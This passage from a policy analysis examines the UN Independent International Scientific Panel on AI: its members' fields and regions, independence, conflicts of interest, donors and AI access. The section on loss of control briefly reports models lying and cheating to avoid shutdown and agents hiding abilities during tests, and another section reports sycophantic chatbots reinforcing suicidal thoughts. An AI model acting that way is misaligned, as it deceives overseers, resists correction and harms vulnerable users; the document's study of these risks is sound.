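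They therefore asked for social scientists, psychologists, and specialists in human rights, the environment and sustainability. They also asked for money. Most of the IPCC's experts still come from richer countries, and scientists elsewhere most often attributed this to a lack of research funding, followed by limited technical capacity and weak support from their institutions.

Governments also had a political reason. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Britain called the ability to reflect diverse perspectives one of the "essential ingredients" of the Panel's legitimacy. A government has an easy excuse to ignore the report if nobody from its region helped write it.

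### How the UN chose the members

The Secretary-General opened the unpaid posts to anyone with the right expertise, except UN employees. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had until 31 October 2025 to send a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English.

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the 40 places. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. The UN says that it first assessed all candidates on their expertise. It then chose the members, taking into account their interdisciplinary perspective, the balance of regions and genders, and the inclusion of developing countries, and gave "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could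 share a nationality or an employer.

Guterres proposed his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The General Assembly appointed all 40 nominees eight days later, over the objection of the United States. Their terms end in February 2029.

This procedure avoids one problem that Canales and colleagues found in the UN's human rights committees, where governments nominate and elect the experts. Civil society groups complain that the governments trade votes and ignore the eligibility criteria. Neither the resolution nor the call gives weights to the Panel's selection criteria, so outsiders can't tell how often regional balance decided between two candidates. Unpaid work in English also favours people whose employers give them the time. The Assembly encouraged donors to pay for travel by participants from developing countries, but travel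 is only part of the cost of taking part.

### The members by field

The count below puts each member in one field, based on the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Members whose biographies mention a profession or training outside computing count under that field, but those who hold a joint post in computing and another subject count under computing.

| Field | Members | Names outside computing |
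|---|---|---|
| Computing, including AI, data science and the design of software for users | 32 | |
| Physics | 2 | Melahat Bilge Demirköz, Román Orús |
| Medicine | 1 | Bilal Mateen |
| Economics | 1 | Leslie Teo |
| Social research on children and digital media | 1 | Sonia Livingstone |
| Philosophy | 1 | Mark Coeckelbergh |
| Journalism | 1 | Maria Ressa |
| Governance of AI | 1 | Andrei Neznamov |

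Classifying the members differently would change the numbers slightly. Mateen and Teo now have jobs in AI, and counting them as computing specialists would raise that group to 34. Martha Palmer also works in linguistics and Aleksandra Korolova in public affairs, and counting them under those fields instead would lower it to 30. On any of these counts, at least three quarters of the members are computing specialists.

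Of the fields that Canales and colleagues asked for, the Panel has social research and some knowledge of human rights, through Livingstone and Ressa. No member's biography identifies them as a psychologist or an environmental scientist, but the biographies are only a few sentences long and may leave out earlier training. The open call probably explains much of this, because it sought experts in "AI and related fields". A psychiatrist who had worked on suicide for 30 years but never on AI would have had little reason to apply.

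Nineteen of the Panel's 40 members are women, whereas the Panel reports that 88% of leading AI researchers are men.

### The members by region

The next table sorts the members by their nationality on the official list and by the UN's five electoral groups. Türkiye, Israel and the United States count with the Western group. The last column shows how many members each group would have if places were proportional to the number of states in each group.

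| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 15 | 6 |

The Western group has two and a half times the places it would have if they were allocated by number of states. Allocation by population would give the Asia-Pacific group more than half the places, and allocation by output of AI research would give the United States and China far more than two each. Twenty-five members come from outside the Western group, a substantial number for a field in which American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

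Nationality is also an imperfect sign of where someone works. Eight of those 25 members, including four of the eight Africans, work at universities in Western-group countries. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, for example, and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zürich. Such scientists may keep close ties with home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But scientists who work abroad are less likely than a colleague in Kampala or Pretoria to see how a local clinic or tax office uses AI day to day.

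A bigger obstacle is that the Panel is only allowed to assess existing research, most of which comes from rich, English-speaking countries. The Panel warns that economic findings from these countries may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. Members from other regions can recognise this gap in the research and know which local studies to look for, but they cannot fill it with their own experience.

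The report includes an example from Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A reviewer who reads only English would see a fluent sentence and have no reason to suspect an error.

### Companion chatbots and mental health

The Panel's findings on companion chatbots draw on at least four fields. It reports that at least 24% of American adults use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship. In the short term, the chatbots can reduce loneliness about as much as contact with a person does. But they can also encourage paranoid or suicidal thoughts in vulnerable users, partly because people prefer answers that agree with them and developers train models on those preferences.

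Each field has its own idea of good evidence for such claims:

- Psychologists look for experiments with a comparison group and a standard scale for loneliness or distress.
- Psychiatrists also publish reports on single patients, which can establish that something happens but not how often.
- Computer scientists send a model many test messages and count the harmful replies.
- Lawyers work with documents and testimony about one case, and a claim stays an allegation until a court has ruled on it.

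These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions without contradicting each other. A chatbot may comfort most lonely adults for a month and still endanger a few teenagers in a crisis. Researchers would probably not detect that danger in an experiment with 200 adults, and they could not learn from a court case that the chatbot comforts most lonely adults.

The joint text blurs some of these differences. In its detailed findings, the Panel writes that court cases "allege" that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths. In the summary, it writes that chatbots' excessive agreement "has been linked to" severe incidents, "including documented deaths". The deaths are documented, but their cause is disputed. A lawyer may read "linked" as an accusation, a statistician as a correlation and a minister as a cause.

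The Panel also reports harmful responses in 9% of interactions, but does not specify in that passage what kind of interactions these were. The figure would describe how chatbots handle a crisis if researchers had posed as suicidal users, but would mean harm on an enormous scale if they had sampled ordinary conversations. A clinical psychologist among the authors might well have asked for that detail.

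### Loss of control over AI agents

The most important evidence so far on the risk that people lose control of AI agents comes from machine learning. Researchers put a model in an artificial situation, repeat the test many times and count how often it breaks its instructions. Security engineers prefer the logs of a real intrusion, which record what an agent did but usually cover a single event. Specialists in industrial accidents would interview staff and read internal messages to find out why nobody stepped in. A lawyer would ask who had a duty to prevent the damage.

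Philosophers raise the prior question of whether a machine without intentions can deceive anyone. The Panel avoids this question by defining deception as behaviour in which a system systematically misleads people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. This is a sensible joint definition because engineers can measure the behaviour and philosophers who doubt that models have intentions can still accept it. However, the paragraph containing this definition then describes models "lying and cheating" to avoid being shut down, which raises the question of intention again.

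The Panel covers organisations and the law more briefly. It notes that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve the result, and that liability rules must take account of who had operational control. It does not analyse how a company's deadlines or chain of command might lead to a loss of control.

Tucker and colleagues' objection to the Panel's first brief fits this imbalance. A panel made up mostly of computing specialists might be expected to focus on the behaviour of machines, although the objection does not prove that the Panel's make-up was the reason for the brief's focus.

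### Objections to breadth

The most common worry about a broad panel is that it will lack technical depth. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a core committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. Four working groups, each the same size as the committee, would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and the Sustainable Development Goals. A committee member would chair each group, so technical experts would stay in charge while up to about 100 people contributed.

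With 32 computing specialists, the Panel has more technical members than that committee would have had. But computing is a wide field, and the 32 include experts in data visualisation, robotics and optimisation. Only two biographies, those of Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel, mention AI safety or alignment by name, though Bengio also works in this area. The Panel may therefore have only a handful of specialists on questions such as whether an agent can hide its abilities during a test. The Assembly allows working groups with outside experts, and these would add expertise without removing any members.

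So far, the Panel's breadth has hurt the integration of its work more than its speed. People from different fields first have to agree on what counts as proof, which could slow a panel down, but the Panel finished its first report in about three months. It seems to have saved time by splitting up some subjects. The report describes chatbots' habit of agreeing with users as a threat to public debate in one place, a failure of alignment in another and a danger to mental health in a third, and no single analysis connects them.

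To reduce the delay, Canales and colleagues suggested that scientific work for the UN should lean towards collecting information from many people and sharing it widely, without necessarily reaching consensus. Its authors would say where experts disagreed. This would suit a mixed group, because a psychiatrist and an engineer could each state what their evidence supports without having to agree on a single statement.

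A broad panel may produce a long list of risks with no order of priority. The Panel says it concentrated on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but does not explain how it chose them. Its report does not rank its eight general findings or its seven subject chapters. The topics it suggests for later briefs range from child safety to space and financial markets.

Ranking the risks would mean comparing a teenager's death with the decline of a language or a failure of the power grid, and science alone cannot settle how much each matters. The Assembly asked for a report that does not prescribe policy, which is a fair reason to leave the final ranking to governments. The Panel could still help them by reporting the same few facts about every risk, such as its severity, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. A panel of 15 machine learning researchers would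 probably write a shorter list, though partly by leaving out harms that none of them studies.

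## Independence, staff and money

Even a panel with a good mix of fields and regions will not persuade many governments if they suspect that someone else decided what it would find. Governments, AI companies and the UN's own agencies all have an interest in the Panel's conclusions, and so far the Panel has relied on some of those governments and agencies for staff and money.

### Independence from governments, companies and the UN

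A rule that keeps out one kind of influence may do nothing about another, so it helps to look at each kind separately.

| Independence from | Main protections | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Members serve in a personal capacity and promise to take no instructions | Governments can nominate candidates, appoint the members and change the Panel's terms |
| Companies | Members disclose their interests and must withdraw from some matters | Nobody has to publish the disclosures, and company employees can be members |
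| The UN | UN employees cannot be members, and the UN does not review the findings | UN employees help to produce the reports |

Members serve in a personal capacity, so a member from Brazil does not speak for Brazil. They are also UN experts on mission, a status for people who carry out a task for the UN without joining its staff. The UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) require these experts to promise in writing not to seek or accept instructions from any government "or other source external to the Organization".

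This promise does not cover instructions from inside the UN, though the Panel's July report makes it sound broader by paraphrasing it without the words "external to the Organization". Experts on mission also promise to act with only the UN's interests in view, which could be awkward for a scientist who has to report that a UN programme on AI does not work.

The Panel's independence from the UN therefore depends on other safeguards. UN employees cannot be members, and the United Nations says that the Panel's support staff do not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that governments cared about this because UN agencies compete for a shrinking pool of donations. Some agencies also lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at the expense of others.

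Governments kept more influence over the selection of candidates. A June 2025 draft of the resolution (UN, 2025) would have required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to candidates nominated by governments and by others. A UN General Assembly draft from July dropped the clause, and the final text in August restored it only for government nominees. That matches what developing countries wanted, although the drafts do not show who asked for the change.

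### Rules on conflicts of interest

The UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Members must keep this information up to date. The resolution does not name anyone to check the disclosures.

The 2002 regulations also bar an expert on mission from helping to manage a business, or holding a financial interest in one, if the expert or the business could benefit from the expert's position at the UN. An expert in that situation must sell the interest or withdraw from the matter. The Secretary-General can request a financial statement, which stays confidential, and decides whether there is a conflict. He must first consult the Assembly if it appointed the member.

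These rules work best for an expert with a narrow task. Someone who owns shares in a shipping company, for example, can leave the room when the discussion turns to ports. But almost anything the Panel writes could affect an AI company, so an AI executive would have very little to work on if the rules were read strictly. A loose reading would make them nearly meaningless. Neither the regulations nor the resolution explains how strictly to apply them to a panel that covers a whole technology.

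*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three other bodies' rules on declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

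Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish every member's interests and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. They stress that the lack of published declarations is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, discloses that she sat on the Advisory Body, which recommended creating the Panel.

Publishing members' finances in full might put off some good candidates who want to keep their savings private. The Panel could instead publish each member's employers, research funders and shareholdings in AI companies, without giving amounts. This disclosure would also benefit the members. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for a worldwide network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel behind it is fully competent.

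### Political legitimacy and scientific credibility

Oweke argues that a body like the Panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that the two are in tension. Governments grant it legitimacy if it responds to their priorities, represents different kinds of countries and takes account of political circumstances. It earns credibility through rigorous methods and the freedom to report what governments would rather not hear.

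Suppose the Panel found that a popular scheme for using AI in schools was harming pupils. If ministers could edit that finding, researchers would stop trusting the report. But if the Panel had never spoken to a minister, governments might decide that it did not understand their schools and ignore the finding. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also tried to combine independence with government involvement in its 2025 proposal.

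The negotiators disagreed about which danger was worse. Developing countries wanted a loose link that would have let governments guide the Panel on administration and governance, but richer countries opposed it. Developing countries also wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts. According to the UN's account of the meeting, Iraq spoke for the developing countries when the Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025. Its delegate warned others not to mistake the group's "considerable flexibility" for giving up core priorities such as capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own skills and institutions. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

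Oweke writes that governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. The resolution does not explain how the Panel should make its rules of procedure. The Panel has no plenary of governments like those of the IPCC and IPBES, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both write the rules and apply them.

The choice of subjects shows why these rules matter. In February 2026 China urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". The Panel's July suggestions for thematic briefs did not include it. Yet UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from a network of UN innovation staff, announced a brief on that subject on 20 November.

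This may be fine. Many developing countries had asked for the same thing, and letting governments suggest a question is much less dangerous than letting them influence the answer. According to the July report, the Panel is ready to take on new tasks from member states. But without a published rule for choosing subjects, outsiders cannot tell whether a subject was chosen for scientific reasons or as a political concession.

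Oweke's two qualities also conflict less in the Panel's procedures than in the content of its work. Both scientists and governments would have more reason to trust the Panel if it published how it selects evidence, reviews drafts and settles disagreements.

### The vote on the members

The United States requested the Assembly's vote of 12 February 2026. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN's account, the United States wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that Lovelace also said her government would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes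 might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The 117 countries that voted in favour included Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia. Of the 193 member states, 72 did not vote.

Several governments replied to the American objection or regretted the vote. Spain, which had led the negotiations with Costa Rica, said AI creates a kind of interdependence that no state can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, called for their fair inclusion in decisions about AI and regretted that anyone had requested a vote. Mexico regretted that the vote covered the list as a whole.

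The charge of overreach fits a regulator better than a panel that can only review research. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the UN published its criteria but not how it weighed them. In the same debate, Britain, which supported the Panel, urged its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues found no clear account of such procedures in the Panel's first report.

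Ukraine abstained because of one name on the list, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Its representative said his links to Russian institutions could create a conflict of interest, and described him as managing a leading state-owned bank. According to the United Nations, Neznamov is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine seems to have overstated his job at the bank, but he does hold both a company post and a national role.

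Other members have roles close to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Such members know what governments need from a report. Outsiders would find it hard to check their promise to take no instructions, because a member who wants to please a government can do so without being told what to write.

### Members who work for technology companies

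Governments agreed widely that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, according to Oweke. He doubts that it can be, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. The United Nations page on the members shows who they are:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
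- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

A count of American companies leaves out some commercial ties. Neznamov is at Sberbank, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief science officer. Several academics on the Panel have also founded or work with companies.

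Company researchers know how their employers train and test models, which outsiders often have to guess. Excluding them would also have deprived the Panel of some scarce expertise, such as Nickel's work on alignment and Tadesse's experience running a laboratory in Kenya.

Part of the worry is that industry pays for much AI research. Oweke argues that this favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society. He adds that some of the four companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. A researcher at such a company might stay silent about a problem without being told to.

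A panel that works by broad consensus rarely votes on individual sentences, so four members may shape the text even though they cannot outvote the other 36. One well-informed member of a small working group may have a lot of influence over a technical passage, especially if nobody else in the group has worked on the systems it describes.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a useful test case because it dealt with an incident at OpenAI. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, while Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it, so all three employers could gain or lose from the brief's wording. The Panel did not say in its press release whether any member had withdrawn from the work.

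The European Union's regulation setting up its own scientific panel on AI is stricter, requiring that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or models (EU, 2025). The four company employees would probably all have failed that test. The EU has a stronger reason to be strict, because its panel advises the regulator that enforces the AI Act. The UN could reasonably compromise by letting company employees contribute to general chapters but keeping them out of any assessment of their employer, its competitors or companies it has invested in.

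### Staff and donors

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates". In practice this means borrowing staff from other work, and the UN was already short of cash in both 2025 and 2026. The UN has limited power to make governments pay their dues. A member state loses its vote in the Assembly only when it owes as much as two full years' contributions.

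The Assembly handled an earlier proposal for a scientific panel differently. In November 2024 one of its committees voted for a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the Secretary-General submitted a statement on the cost to the UN, *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*. The AI Panel has nearly twice as many members but has not been promised new money.

The resolution invites voluntary contributions for anything beyond existing resources, and the UN must make these contributions public. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names four donors in its July report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund. The Panel's support staff write in the report that the Panel could not have done its work without these contributions, some of which were in kind.

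The July report does not give the amounts or any conditions attached to the gifts. As a hypothetical example, if one donor gave 70% of the money and three others gave 10% each, losing the first would probably stop the Panel's work, while losing one of the others would cause minor disruption. The donors' names alone do not show whether the Panel depends this heavily on one of them. Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect one government's money with one report. They also find it awkward that a body warning about concentrated power relies on three rich countries and a fund that grew out of the technology industry.

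*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Whatever the details, publishing the donation amounts and the members' interests from the start would have made more of this public before a newspaper reported it.

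The July report lists 21 people who supported the Panel, without indicating how much of their time they gave:

| Work | People | Home organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and general support | 4 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Communications | 3 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
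| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), UN human rights office (2), UN Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

Only 12 of the 21 appear to have worked directly on the content, and none of them came from the coordinating office. The three editors report to the Panel on the substance of its texts and to their university on administrative matters. The July report describes no similar arrangement for the rapporteurs, who normally record and summarise a group's discussions. A rapporteur from an agency with its own AI programmes could find it hard to help with a chapter that criticises those programmes.

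According to Oweke, governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone to support the Panel, and preferred to draw on a working group of UN agencies. In the resulting arrangement, the office coordinates and other agencies lend staff. Governments had also envisioned purely administrative and logistical help, but the United Nations now includes "other substantive support" if the Panel asks for it. That may be unavoidable when the members are unpaid and have other jobs. If each of the 40 members gave one day a week, their combined time would equal that of eight full-time staff.

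### A test of capacity

In 2024 Canales and colleagues asked for institutional capacity, which requires a mandate, people, money, data and procedures. The UN's assessment, monitoring and scanning can each be tested on these five requirements. An average score would be misleading because the five depend on each other.

| Requirement | Scientific assessment | Risk monitoring | Horizon scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
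| Mandate | Yes | No clear mandate | Partial, through thematic briefs |
| People | 40 unpaid experts and borrowed staff | No team assigned | The same experts could do it |
| Money | Gifts of unknown size | No dedicated money known | No dedicated money known, but little needed |
| Data | Published research | No right to company data | Mostly public sources |
| Procedures | Only partly public | No fixed indicators or triggers | One survey, in 2024 |

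The UN can now carry out scientific assessments. Within five months of its first report, the Panel had also issued briefs on AI agents and capacity-building, which is a good pace for unpaid experts. The weak points are money and procedures. If the donors stopped giving, the Panel would keep its mandate but might be unable to meet in person or pay for drafting help. Unclear procedures do less immediate damage, but they make it easier for a government to dismiss an unwelcome finding.

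The UN lacks most of what it needs to monitor AI risks. The Panel could collect the same few figures from published sources each year as part of its assessment, since the resolution does not forbid it. But it cannot require anyone to supply them, and incident reports that are already mandatory go to other authorities. The Panel also has no laboratory. Britain's AISI spent five months on a single test network, while the Panel's 21 supporters work only on coordination, fundraising, communications, editing and recording.

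For some risks, the UN could rely on AISI's results instead of having its own monitors, as long as AISI keeps testing and publishing. But one government would still choose the tests, and the UN would have no say if that government decided to keep a result secret. Written agreements with several national institutes would make the arrangement more reliable at fairly low cost.

Horizon scanning would be the cheapest missing function to add. The Panel already has enough members for a scan and mainly lacks a procedure and someone to run it. One full-time organiser and a yearly workshop might be enough for a first attempt, though that is a guess based on how small the conservation scans are.

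### The coming review of the Panel's terms

The Assembly may, but need not, reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. The resolution sets no end date, so the Panel would presumably continue if the Assembly did nothing. The current members should still be in office during the review.

In 2027 the Panel's members will publish a report that governments can read just before deciding the Panel's future. This may tempt the members to soften a finding that would annoy a large group of countries, even if nobody asks them to. A fixed term of six or eight years would reduce that temptation, but it would also make a badly designed panel harder to correct.

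Governments will prepare for the review through the second Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments on priority areas for international AI governance. The July 2025 UN General Assembly draft called for full negotiations and a declaration, but the final text calls only for "common understandings".

The review would be the obvious occasion to give the Panel a regular budget or to assign risk monitoring to a UN body. It would also let governments reopen questions they left vague in 2025. Developing countries could ask again for a formal link between governments and the Panel, and the United States could try to close the Panel. Some improvements need no new resolution and could be made before the review begins. Donors could pool their money and disclose the amounts, and the Panel's members could publish their interests and procedures.

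## Access to the benefits of AI

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written comments on what the meeting should cover. According to the ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Much of what governments want under that heading is access, but people use that word for several things, which differ in what can go wrong and in whether anyone can undo the damage.

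### Seven things called access

| Kind of access | Example | Main risks | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of finished tools | A chatbot for nurses | Errors in local conditions, dependence on one company | Yes |
| Open models | A model that a university downloads and adapts | Removal of safeguards | No |
| Computing power | Time on a regional cluster | Misuse, pressure from the owner | Yes if rented, hardly if sold |
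| Data in local languages | Recordings of everyday speech | Loss of privacy, surveillance | Not once others have copied them |
| Training | A course for officials | Bias towards one supplier's products | Yes, by changing the course |
| Money | A grant for a data centre | Waste, political conditions | Only payments not yet made |
| A say in how AI develops | A seat on a standards committee | Slower decisions | Yes |

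A company can correct a finished tool for every user overnight, but it can also cut off a whole country. The more common problem is that a tool fits local conditions poorly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not suit the way people use AI locally. A fraud in East Africa, for example, might run through mobile payments in a local language. In one national health app, an AI assistant got 93% of first assessments of patients right, while a comparable foreign product got 85% right and so made about twice as many mistakes.

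A hospital that adapts an open model can keep its patients' data in the country, and the developer can't withdraw the model later. This also means nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Other users can train it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see them doing so. The Panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for every type of open release. It rates this ability highest for closed models, "but currently insufficient".

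A UN programme that helps a ministry use a public model adds little to the danger of criminal misuse, since criminals can already download the same model. Paying for the release of a new, more capable model could add a good deal to it.

The risks of providing computing power depend heavily on who owns the machines. The owner of a foreign cluster can stop a harmful job, but can also threaten to cut off a government during a trade dispute. Installing processors in a country's own data centre removes that threat, but also most outside control over how they are used. Language data raise a different problem, because software that understands a minority language can help a clinic talk to patients but can also help the police listen to phone calls.

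Training is the least risky item on the list, because a teacher who finds a mistake in a course can correct it next term. But a course on finding security flaws could also help attackers. The risk of funding depends mainly on what the money buys.

A say in how AI develops is the hardest kind of access to provide, because no donor can simply hand it over. The Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems suit their needs.

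### How unequal access is

The Panel's clearest figures are about who produces AI. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Some steps in making AI chips are even more concentrated. Three companies each have at least 80% of their market: ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines; TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips; and NVIDIA in the United States, which designs them.

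The figures on use are rougher. More than a billion people, or about one in eight, use conversational AI every week. The Panel says that 25% of the world's population is offline, while Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) quotes the Secretary-General as saying one third. The two figures differ by roughly 700 million people, perhaps because they refer to different years or use different definitions. On either figure, a programme that only paid for chatbot subscriptions would miss a large share of the people it was meant for.

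Language excludes many people who have an internet connection. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. Recent studies suggest that the performance gap between dominant and neglected languages is not narrowing. However, more than 1,000 neglected languages already have the social, digital and data foundations that AI would need to support them. A limited budget for language data would probably achieve the most if spent on these languages.

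These numbers can't be combined into a single measure of access. A nurse in Kenya can use a model that runs in Virginia, so Kenya's share of computing power is a poor indicator of her access. It is a better indicator of whether her government could build a model, or test one without the developer's help. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, which suggests that many have not yet decided which kind of access they want most.

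### Why tools alone bring unequal benefits

The Panel describes a chain from technology to access, then adoption, then the spread of AI across firms and regions, and finally economic results. Access determines who could use a tool. Adoption means building the tool into everyday work, which takes skills, reliable data and changes in how an organisation operates. Factories had electricity for decades before their productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors.

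Schools are at an early stage of the same process. In 2024 about a third of teachers reported using AI, and around 40% had received training in it. The most common reason teachers gave for not using it was a lack of knowledge and skills, which free software would not have solved.

The eye screening in India relied on an existing care network to treat patients. Health tools also need reliable translation. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an app that translated clinical advice to and from Kinyarwanda, and later studies in Kenya found better outcomes with similar support in English. The Rwandan result is weaker evidence because staff may like a tool that doesn't help their patients.

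The Panel's general finding is plausible, but many of its examples are successes in places that already had the necessary staff and institutions. A trial that gave the same tool to clinics with and without a referral system would test the finding more directly and show how much of the benefit depends on referrals.

Canales and colleagues add that the people running an access programme should first check whether AI is the best way to reach their goal. A district that loses vaccines because its refrigerators fail may need a generator more than a forecasting model. Canales and colleagues also support a suggestion from the Royal Society workshop that the UN publish a report on the gaps in data, computing power and talent in poorer countries.

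### Gavi, CERN, EMBL and the IAEA

Four of the seventeen bodies in the 2024 civil society report are directly relevant to access. One of them, Gavi, is an alliance of governments, companies, charities and UN agencies that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines. Canales and colleagues liked its investment in local health systems and its ability to bargain with powerful drug companies. They also wanted to copy its openness about spending and its board seat for civil society. But they reported criticism that Gavi had favoured new, expensive vaccines over wider use of cheaper ones, and that the people who receive the vaccines have no direct say in how it is run.

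A similar buyer for AI could negotiate one price for 50 health ministries. But while a vaccine works in much the same way in Peru and Nepal, a medical chatbot needs new data and tests in each language, so more of the budget would have to go to local staff. The buyer would also be tempted to choose the newest product.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets scientists from many countries share machines that few could afford alone. It publishes its research openly, does no military work and licenses some inventions to its member states. Canales and colleagues admired its independence and suggested that a similar organisation for AI could offer poorer countries easier licence terms. They wanted civil society to have more influence than it has at CERN.

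CERN's openness is harder to copy than its shared machines, because publishing a powerful AI model could endanger people, whereas publishing measurements of particle collisions endangers hardly anyone. A shared AI laboratory could let researchers from all its members use its computers and still decide case by case which models to release.

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) also shares research facilities, but users have to apply and bring their own funding. As Canales and colleagues point out, this favours well-funded institutions in rich countries. If the UN gave a university in Malawi 1,000 hours on a supercomputer, the university might still be unable to pay an engineer to prepare the data. An access programme therefore has to fund users as well as machines.

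The civil society report suggests attaching conditions to support, as the IAEA does when it requires countries that want its knowledge and training to follow its standards. For AI, this might mean that a ministry receives computing power for a welfare system only after adopting data protection rules and a way for citizens to appeal. Such conditions give governments a reason to accept safeguards without forcing them to. They could also shut out the countries with the fewest lawyers and engineers, unless the same programme helped those countries meet them.

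### Promoting and policing one technology

Canales and colleagues think the IAEA's double role as promoter and watchdog would be hard to copy for AI, because one body would have to impose binding safeguards on some countries while urging the rest to use more AI. They also criticise the agency for its slow response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster and for a governing board that favours rich countries and existing nuclear powers.

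The worry about incentives is reasonable, because officials whose budget grows with the number of projects they start have a motive to play down bad news about those projects. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar arrangement, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

But this criticism is in some tension with the praise for the IAEA's conditions. The agency can attach standards to its help partly because it provides both. If one UN body wrote the safeguards for AI and another handed out the money, the second might ignore the safeguards. A written agreement between them could prevent this. For example, a fund might pay for a public AI system only after an independent tester, paid the same fee whatever the result, had confirmed that the system met the standards.

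The IAEA's problem is therefore a reason not to let the same officials promote AI and judge its safety. It is a weaker argument against having both functions within the UN, because the UN already consists of many separate bodies. The UN also does not police AI at present, so any conflict between the two functions could only be a milder one. Such a conflict could arise in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helps governments adopt AI and also coordinates the Panel's support staff. The main protection against this is the Panel's freedom to publish without UN approval.

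### The UN's network, fund and advice

In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. The resolution showed wide political support for this work but created no fund. Two months later the Advisory Body made more specific proposals: a network of centres to share expertise, computing power and training data, and a global fund to collect money and in-kind contributions from public and private donors.

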